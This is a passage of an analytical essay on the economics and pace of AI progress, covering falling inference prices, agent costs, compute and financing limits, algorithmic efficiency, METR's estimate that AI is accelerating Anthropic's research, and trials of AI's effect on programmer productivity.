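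The gap between halving and a 13-fold fall probably arises partly because Roodman follows whichever model is cheapest at a given score, whereas Zhu's index covers the market more broadly, including models that few careful buyers would choose. Zhu's result is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changes the ranking of the models, but it moves the yearly price change by 0.49 log points.

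Zhu also finds that the price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models use so many more tokens that the lower price per token no longer offsets the increase. This is consistent with Roodman. A buyer who accepted last year's quality of work could pay much less, but many buyers move to the newer model and use more tokens on each task.

Readers of Roodman and Bye's summary raised two further objections. Nils Lehr pointed out that investors are covering large losses at AI companies, so some of the price cuts may be subsidies. Another commenter, Mira, argued that real work requires retries, checks and a person to approve the result, so its total cost is probably falling much more slowly than the cost of answering a test question. Both seem right, although a subsidy would have to grow very quickly to explain much of a 13-fold fall every year.

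### What does an hour of an agent's work cost?

METR's time horizons show how long a task the best agents can complete, but not whether the result is worth paying for. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) addresses this by calculating an hourly cost, which is the cost of running an agent on a task at its 50% time horizon divided by the length of that horizon. If an agent with a two-hour horizon spends $20 on a task that takes a person two hours, it costs $10 an hour, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

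Ord used a METR chart that shows how the horizon grows with the money spent per task. From each model's curve he read off the point with the lowest hourly cost, which he calls the sweet spot, and a later saturation point, where 10% more money makes the horizon only 1% longer. He couldn't get the answer from METR's total spending on each model, because METR keeps running a model until more spending stops helping, and sometimes long after.

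At their sweet spots, the agents cost between 40 cents an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $40 an hour, for o3. A human software engineer costs about $120 an hour. Longer tasks cost much more per hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much in total. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour and would fail half the tasks.

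Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord concluded that he had moderate evidence of an exponential rise, and that practical uses of agents would fall further behind METR's trend over time. He acknowledged that his data covered few models and that the prices for OpenAI's newer models were estimates based on the older o1. Later, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, he described his result as "weak evidence of a noisy trend".

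The calculation has a more serious problem. The chart's costs are spending limits, and a limit has to cover the longest tasks that help raise the horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon also completes some tasks of four hours or more. Dividing the budget for those longer tasks by two hours makes the agent look more expensive than it is, and the error is larger for some models than for others.

Among METR's published runs, successful ones near each model's horizon have typically cost a few percent of what a person would charge. Contrary to Ord's fear, that share hasn't grown as horizons have lengthened. Successful runs may well be cheaper than failed ones, but the share hasn't trended upward with failures included either. Longer tasks cost more in total, which fits Zhu's finding about the price per task, but they also replace more human work.

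A new ability that is too expensive at first may not stay that way for long. Suppose an agent can do a job for ten times what customers will pay. If the price falls 13-fold a year, they have to wait about 11 months, but if it only halves each year, as in Zhu's index, they have to wait more than three years. The delay grows only if each new ability starts out further above an affordable price than the last. Epoch AI made a similar reply to Ord's argument about reinforcement learning. It agreed that harder tasks often need more steps, and that a developer can't spread the cost of those steps over more users as it can with training, but it stressed how quickly the cost of a fixed ability falls.

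### How much would progress slow if spending stopped growing?

The rising cost of the best models matters because the pace of progress has depended on rapid growth in compute. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If better methods also cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of three each year, effective compute grows about 15-fold a year.

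The table shows what slower growth would do to an imaginary score that rises by ten points for every tenfold increase in effective compute. Methods improve threefold a year in every row. The second row uses a forecast in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the largest training runs could grow 125-fold by 2030, or about 3.3-fold a year over four years, without reaching hard limits in energy, chips or data. The fourth row uses the 1.4-fold yearly improvement in chips assumed in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*.

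| Scenario | Growth in training compute | Growth in effective compute | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth since 2020 continues | 5-fold | 15-fold | 11.8 |
| 125-fold growth over four years | 3.3-fold | 10-fold | 10.0 |
| Largest runs grow with the supply of new chips | 2.5-fold | 7.5-fold | 8.8 |
| Spending stays flat while chips improve | 1.4-fold | 4.2-fold | 6.2 |
| Compute stops growing | none | 3-fold | 4.8 |

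If developers spent the same amount on training every year, effective compute would grow about fourfold a year instead of 15-fold, and progress would slow to roughly half its earlier pace. Methods would have to improve almost 11-fold a year to make up for the flat spending.

Halving may be too optimistic, since researchers need compute to test new methods and might find fewer if they have less of it, or too pessimistic, since developers could move compute from other uses into training for a while. Still, the example suggests that progress would slow severely, but continue, if spending stopped growing. Even in the forecast with no hard limits, compute grows somewhat more slowly than it has in the past few years.

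### Who pays?

AI companies are still bringing in enough money to expand quickly. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Anthropic's share was reportedly $65 billion by the end of July. In the third quarter, Anthropic was spending about $40 billion a year on compute, so by these estimates its revenue more than covered its compute, though it also has other costs.

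Companies have to order chips and buildings well before the revenue arrives. Anthropic, for example, announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its yearly revenue was below $9 billion. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan.

The larger part is $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU AI chips. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders, who can claim the equipment if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, has promised to cover much of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. The largest protected portion pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection pays 8.5%. The unprotected lenders are also repaid last, so only part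 of the difference in interest rates is due to Broadcom's promise.

The other part, about $15.2 billion, is for building five data centres, which the company Fluidstack will rent and provide to Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack can't pay the rent.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The case is convincing for the near term, since lenders committed much of this money before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026. It is less convincing for a downturn. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic might struggle to pay just as Google and Broadcom lost AI business of their own, and used AI equipment would probably be hard to sell. The hardware also loses value quickly as better chips arrive, as *Sovereign by necessity?* notes.

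The sums are also becoming large even for the richest companies. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building at the same rate. Epoch AI puts the world's capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. If that tripled twice, it would reach about $9 trillion, more than a quarter of the present US economy, so spending can't keep growing at recent rates for many more years unless AI greatly enlarges the economy.

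How long spending can grow depends on demand. According to an estimate in Stewart's October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 million to 170 million agents at once, using the best models. Running non-stop, these agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 720 million full-time employees. If companies find profitable uses for that much work, they can pay for another round of chips. If companies have no useful work for most of the agents, lenders will notice well before growth reaches a physical limit.

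### Chips, electricity and land

The supply of chips is still growing quickly, though not as fast as just after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between generations of Nvidia chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips, measured by computing power, doubled in a single quarter of 2026.

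Growth in raw computing power understates the growth in what the chips can do for users. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compares chips by how well they run agents, which depends on their memory and how fast they exchange data as well as on computing power. By that measure, capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

The largest training runs have grown about twice as fast each year as the recent supply of new chips, so they have used a growing share of available compute. If the largest run used 3% of that compute and its share doubled every year, it would reach 96% in five years. The share can still grow for now, since Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably goes to uses other than the leading developers' models. Once the share can't grow any further, the largest runs can grow only as fast as total supply, as in the third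 row of the table.

Developers also need sites that can house and power the chips. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about as much computing power as 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. At the record pace, two more years of growth from that size would produce a site that needs about 12 gigawatts with the same chips. More efficient chips would lower that figure, but the site would still need a great deal of electricity. For comparison, all the AI chips in the world currently draw tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state.

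An AI company can avoid some of this by spreading its chips over several sites. Anthropic's five data centres have different developers and draw on different power markets, so construction can go ahead at all five at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies can increasingly train a model across several data centres, which reduces the need for a single giant site.

Developers still need communities that will accept data centres. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in early November 2026. The votes don't stop construction elsewhere, and Bogaart and colleagues put the US share of the AI compute installed since 2022 at 72%, so the country has hardly been short of willing sites so far. But a good site needs a large grid connection as well as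 permits, so developers can't easily replace one just by buying other land. Local opposition therefore seems more likely to cause delays and raise costs than to halt growth.

In an older forecast, Epoch AI considered such limits and judged that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030 if developers were willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. That is about 400 times as many operations as it estimates for Grok 4, the largest run it had identified. To reach that size by 2030, the largest runs would have to grow three- to fourfold a year, close to the rate in the second row of the table.

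### Running short of text

Developers can't buy more human writing than exists. According to the refitted Chinchilla formula, a developer with 125 times the compute should train on about ten times as much text.

The formula also predicts the effect of adding compute without new text. With 100 times Chinchilla's compute, the reducible loss falls by 56% if the text grows along with the model, but by about 42% if all the extra compute goes into making the model larger. Without more text, no increase in model size could remove much more than half of Chinchilla's reducible loss, because the rest comes from the limited data. Newer models learn from much more text than Chinchilla did, so the exact numbers would differ, but the penalty for not adding text is moderate at first and becomes severe as compute grows.

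Developers have partly avoided a shortage of new text by relying more on reinforcement learning and on text produced by other models. The best models have kept improving since the press reported a data shortage in 2024, so a lack of new text has not stopped progress. But it may explain why more of that progress has come from training after pretraining, where gains may not spread as widely.

### The AI100 panel's verdict

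In November 2026, a panel of 12 experts led by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford published the third report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). The panel judged that scaling had driven the main advances of the past five years and was now reaching its limits. According to Constantin, the panel wrote that new, high-quality data is running short and that compute for the best models costs too much. It expects developers to rely more on smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. It also wrote that AI "is not yet paying its way", referring to both company returns and the wider economy.

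The panel's claim about data is well supported, but its claim about compute is harder to reconcile with what companies are doing. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and investors have kept lending. The day before the report appeared, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set the record on Epoch AI's capability index. The model's training data and compute aren't public, so the record doesn't prove that larger runs still work as well as they used to, but it would be surprising if progress in the field had already stalled.

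Developers also need compute for longer reasoning, which makes every request more expensive. Ord expects this to limit both how many people a company can serve and how many can afford the service. More encouragingly, the capacity to run agents has been growing faster than raw computing power, according to Li's figures.

*AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports the AI100 panel's conclusion that scaling "is running into data and compute constraints", which are moving the field towards reasoning and inference. The panel also allows that the current pace might continue, in which case it expects the next five years to surprise people as much as the past five did.

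## Can better methods, and AI that does research, offset diminishing returns?

The previous section's table depends heavily on the assumption that better methods will keep cutting the compute needed by a factor of three each year, even if compute stops growing. Methods might improve more slowly if budgets stop growing, or faster if AI does much of the research.

### Measuring better methods

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing the compute that old and new methods need to reach the same performance. If last year's methods need 3 × 10²⁵ operations to reach a given loss and this year's need 10²⁵, the new methods are three times as efficient.

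Ho and colleagues, in a widely cited estimate, put the efficiency gain from better language-model methods at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or an average factor of about 2.5 a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, could account for a 3,360-fold gain over the same period, or a factor of 2.1 a year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that better methods cut the compute needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, again a factor of about 2.5 a year.

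These figures cover pretraining only. Another estimate puts the switch to reasoning models on a par with ten times as much pretraining compute.

### Gains that grow with compute

To find out which inventions produced the gains, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements one at a time from a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. With all of them, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design it replaced. Even with generous allowances for inventions they hadn't tested, the total gain was less than 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

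They then trained both designs at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer. The Transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew, so its advantage rose from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. If the reducible loss falls as C^−a with the old design and as C^−b with the new one, where C is compute, the efficiency gain grows as C^(1 − a/b). For example, if a is four-fifths of b, the gain grows tenfold with every 100,000-fold increase in compute.

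When the results are extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the switch to Transformers improves training efficiency by a factor of 352. Replacing Kaplan's advice on model size with Chinchilla's improves it by a further factor of 3.7, because the wrong advice wastes a larger share of compute as budgets grow. All the other improvements together contribute a factor of 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the progress came from two changes that help large developers much more than small ones. For someone training with only 10¹⁶ operations, methods may have improved 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement in chips that Moore's law would bring over the same period.

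Scale dependence can also make old inventions look like continuing progress. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, are about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers at any size. But compared with an LSTM, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models appears to become 63% more efficient each year, even if nobody invents anything new. Those apparent gains would end if compute stopped growing.

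The extrapolation is long, from tiny models to budgets of about 10²² operations. When the team varied the difference between the two slopes by 25%, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress. However, the experiments didn't cover better training data or methods invented after 2023, either of which could be important. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the move away from LSTMs can't explain any of the 700-fold gain since 2019.

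### How many doublings does progress need?

Lu argues that scaling can continue only if efficiency keeps doubling. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, halving the reducible loss takes 49 times the compute, or about 5.6 doublings. A developer with a fixed supply of money and power has to get all of those doublings from better chips, methods and systems, and the next halving takes another 5.6.

If chips improve 1.4-fold a year and methods threefold, that takes 2.7 years. It takes 7.5 years if efficiency doubles every 16 months, the rate an earlier study measured for image-recognition methods between 2012 and 2019. Lu compares the situation to Moore's law, which worked more as a shared expectation that guided the chip industry's investment than as a law of nature.

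The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show that developers will achieve what they need. They can also keep buying more chips for as long as they can raise the money. But if Gundlach's team is right, part of the gain from better methods appears only as compute grows, so a developer that ran out of money would also gain less from better methods.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Better methods come from research, which also has diminishing returns. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied industries from agriculture to semiconductors and found that steady growth required ever more research effort. According to Cunningham and colleagues, studies of software and AI methods suggest the same.

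AI might supply that extra effort. Cunningham's team worked out when its help would be enough for progress to speed itself up, with no additional people or chips. In their model, the efficiency of the best methods affects further research in two ways. It makes the next improvement harder or easier to find, and it makes AI more capable, which helps researchers. Progress speeds up if

s + c × h > 1

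- s is the percentage change in the pace of new improvements when efficiency rises by 1%, leaving aside any help from AI.
- c is the percentage by which AI's capabilities rise when efficiency rises by 1%.
- h is the percentage by which the pace of new improvements rises when AI's capabilities rise by 1%.

Pace here means the absolute amount of efficiency added per year. If the total is 1, the pace doubles whenever efficiency doubles, so efficiency grows by a constant percentage each year. If the total is below 1, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last.

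The table shows two invented cases, one on each side of the threshold. In both, the first doubling takes a year and s is 0.4. AI's contribution, c × h, is 0.3 in one case and 0.9 in the other.

| Doubling of efficiency | Total of 0.7 | Total of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 14.8 months | 9.7 months |
| Third | 18.2 months | 7.9 months |
| Fourth | 22.4 months | 6.4 months |

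With a total of 1.3, the times shrink so fast that efficiency would become infinite after a little over five years. That can't happen, so the total would have to fall at some point, perhaps because researchers ran short of compute for experiments or because AI couldn't do some essential part of the work.

AI is also useful below the threshold. Without its help, the fourth doubling in the first case would take 42 months instead of 22. If developers also keep adding staff and chips, AI may have to make up only the remaining shortfall to keep progress steady.

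Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for today's AI, each extra point on the ECI would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% to cross the threshold. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that compounds to a 2.4-fold gain, compared with the fourfold gain needed to cross the threshold. The team calls the calculation rough and thinks the effect has been getting stronger.

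### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most direct published evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises it. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

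METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

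The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The lower figure seems to represent the field better. The best public scores on Epoch AI's index have risen hardly any faster since August 2025 than before, so some of Anthropic's acceleration may have come from catching up.

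A single large jump could also look like a faster trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could fit one jump, at Claude Mythos, with the same pace before and after. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before fitted quite well. If so, Anthropic has still sped up, but by less than METR's headline figure.

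METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably contributed to the speed-up's start in late 2025. If Anthropic is moving 1.9 times as fast as before and 80% of the increase comes from AI, it would be moving about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR found that AI working entirely on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

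Outsiders can't check the 80%. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the redactions also limit how well readers can assess that finding.

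METR has some independence from Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that it relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR acknowledged that it could lose access if it criticises redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

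### How much faster are the researchers?

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why, if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

Suppose growth in compute and better methods contributed equally to past progress. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and researchers get no more compute for experiments than they would have anyway, tripling the pace of discovery takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range for the increase in labour is four to nine times.

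Diminishing returns raise the figure further. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and Anthropic can't hire people fast enough to compensate, so AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that researchers now get about ten times as much done, as if each day gave them ten days to work. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a figure of about twelve.

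The other evidence on researchers' output is weaker. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), also of METR, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree. A gain of just over twofold would be far too small to support Cotra's argument, but Kwa's figure is a minimum and covers an earlier period.

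Cotra's argument also shows how a large speed-up could be temporary. If AI made every researcher ten times as productive and then stopped improving, Anthropic would make rapid progress for a while but slow down as good ideas became harder to find. To prevent that, each generation of AI has to speed up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of the next step. Cotra thinks the gains could instead compound very quickly, and she notes that simply extrapolating the trend would put superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year.

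### Can AI choose the right experiments?

If AI only wrote code, researchers would still have to decide what to test. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures part of that judgement. Models and human experts worked on eight open-ended AI research problems, designing experiments and drawing conclusions from the results. The same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone, so programming skill made little difference. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on an H100 chip.

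The best human attempt on each problem, from a pool of 24 experts, used an estimated 2.3 times as much compute for experiments as Claude Opus 5.5 needed to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A Claude run cost about a thirtieth as much as the average expert's.

The best models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Judged by their final scores, however, the models have kept a steady doubling time of 14.6 months. Diminishing returns within each problem could explain the difference. When experts need many more experiments to gain the last few points, a model that scores slightly higher than before can count as several times more efficient. The three-month doubling is the relevant figure for a laboratory short of compute, but it doesn't show that models' judgement improves at that rate.

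Models in TasteVal also start from a problem that somebody else has chosen. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to choosing one, by showing models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asking which was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance and an estimated 77% for other researchers. A score this close to chance probably means that the model often couldn't tell which proposal was more promising, although a model with better judgement than people's would also lose marks, because human opinion was the standard.

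### Is the feedback strong enough?

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects extremely fast progress compared with almost any other technology. But he doubts that the process can sustain itself. He calculates from the best current data that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to do that, because each advance takes more resources than the last and better AI may be needed just to keep up the present pace.

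Naam uses the same model as Cunningham's team, but their estimate of 9% would have to rise by less than a factor of two to reach 15%. Such a large disagreement suggests that the answer depends heavily on the data used in the model. Naam was writing in September, before METR's assessment, and argued in part that AI progress showed no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's findings make it harder to deny that Anthropic has sped up. But Anthropic was adding compute throughout, so its speed-up doesn't show that progress could sustain itself without more chips.

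The scale-dependent methods that Gundlach's team studied give sceptics another argument. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) considers how much weight it deserves. Davidson defines r as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If r is above 1, doubling research inputs more than doubles efficiency. Once AI does the research, more efficient AI adds to those inputs, so progress accelerates even with a fixed supply of chips.

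Past estimates of r may be too high because training runs grew after researchers found new methods, which made those methods look better than they would have with the same compute. Davidson agrees with this objection but thinks the error is probably small. He guesses that AI companies compare new methods with ones from only a few months or a year earlier, so compute grows little in between.

He illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the new model with the old methods would take 10²⁶ operations, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. A fair test would use the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ operations. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that result, the new methods are actually 2.5 times as efficient.

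On a logarithmic scale, the correction removes about a quarter of the gain. An r of 2 would fall only to about 1.5, but an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, below the threshold of 1. Whether the effect is small enough to ignore therefore depends on how close r is to 1 and on the actual size of the correction.

Gundlach's figures partly support Davidson. At the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer was new, it was already about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM. At 2023 levels, it was about 352 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, roughly three-quarters of the 2023 gain was already available in 2017. But the same team warns that a method with large benefits at scale may look unremarkable in a small experiment, so AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could run thousands of small tests and still miss it.

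Davidson wants AI companies to publish how well their new methods perform with the previous year's compute. Outsiders could then replace his invented number with a measured one.

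## How much more do programmers produce with AI?

Programmers adopted language models early and use them heavily. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which more than 70% of developers reported using AI every day in 2026. If AI makes any workers much more productive, the gains should appear first in software.

Published estimates range from a 19% slowdown to 17 times as many lines of code, partly because researchers count different things. Developers work in a repository, which holds a project's code and its history. They save small sets of changes as commits, then bundle the commits into a pull request, a request for colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the main code. From time to time, the team packages the code as a release for users. AI can make writing code much faster while having little effect on releases.

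### A coin flip for every task

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial that people still quote as evidence that AI slows programmers down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 developers were paid $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years.

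Each developer listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that job. Because the jobs were listed first, nobody could look more productive by writing longer code or splitting one job into three. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

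The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. At those rates, a job that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, but the programmer would believe it took 48. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting on average that AI would save nearly 40% of the time.

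The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, but they were wrong about whether AI would speed them up or slow them down. The correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and they knew their own code so well that AI had little to add. The projects were big and complicated, and the AI didn't use the unwritten knowledge that experienced contributors rely on. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work, compared with 4% waiting for it. The evidence for any single cause is thin, because 246 tasks are too few to split into many groups. Weak models and unfamiliar editors are less likely explanations, because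 the developers mostly used the best models of the time, and those working in a familiar kind of editor slowed down too.

The result comes from sixteen people doing short tasks on mature projects with tools that are now well out of date. The team thought that AI might speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code considerably, and that better models might soon reverse the result even on mature projects like these. Agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already write the core of many of the requested changes, but they typically left out documentation and important tests.

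### Developers who won't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported that the trial's results were unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones contributed data on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, it estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's time.

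Both estimates are probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they held some tasks back. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also lowered the pay to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to work without AI.

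Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change the measured saving. Suppose a developer has eight jobs that take 2 hours each without AI and 1.9 hours with it, and one job that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI cuts the total from 36 hours to 17.2, a saving of 52%. If the developer keeps the big job out of the trial, the measured saving is 5%. The real bias is probably smaller than in this example, since METR thinks the problem affects only a minority of developers and tasks. Work was also hard to time when developers ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked.

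METR (2026) took the new data as evidence that recent models speed developers up materially, while those of early 2025 slowed them down. That seems fair, but it is hard to tell from the trial how large the speed-up is.

METR's latest estimate avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from late November, randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of working time to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot covered only one task, with an unusually clear measure of success, and its design can't show how fast people would have been without AI. But such a large difference between two models from the past year or so is a good reason not to apply the 2025 results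 to current tools.

### Faster at what?

Because trials are so hard to run, researchers have returned to surveys. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4- to 2-fold, depending on how the question was worded.

Both answers can be honest. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests, at an hour each. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer starts producing four documents and eight pull requests a day. There are three ways to calculate the gain:

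- The old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%.
- The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%.
- If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to 5.7, a gain of 41%.

The gain in value falls between the other two as long as people know what AI can do for them and choose their tasks accordingly. The gap between those two widens as AI improves at some tasks and not others. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the other two gains become 67% and 200%, and the gain in value becomes 124%.

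The second method, in which people estimate how long their recent work would have taken without AI, gives the highest figure. That work may include things they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as an interactive dashboard for data of minor importance to the project. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks". Some of the jobs that developers kept out of the second trial may have been of this kind. If so, the trial missed a large saving of time but a smaller gain in value.

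The same problem affects estimates from records of AI use. METR (2026) had a language model estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 Claude Code sessions would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings for the seven METR staff involved ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. The researcher treated these figures as a soft upper limit and believed the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

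Some people also overestimate how much AI helps them. METR examined seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two of them had public work to check, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave lower answers than any other group. Respondents do seem to believe their answers, since the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may lean towards enthusiasts.

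The same problem appears outside METR's studies. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) reviewed 45 papers and reports on AI coding assistants and found that results based on perception were more positive than objective ones.

### A company orders a doubling

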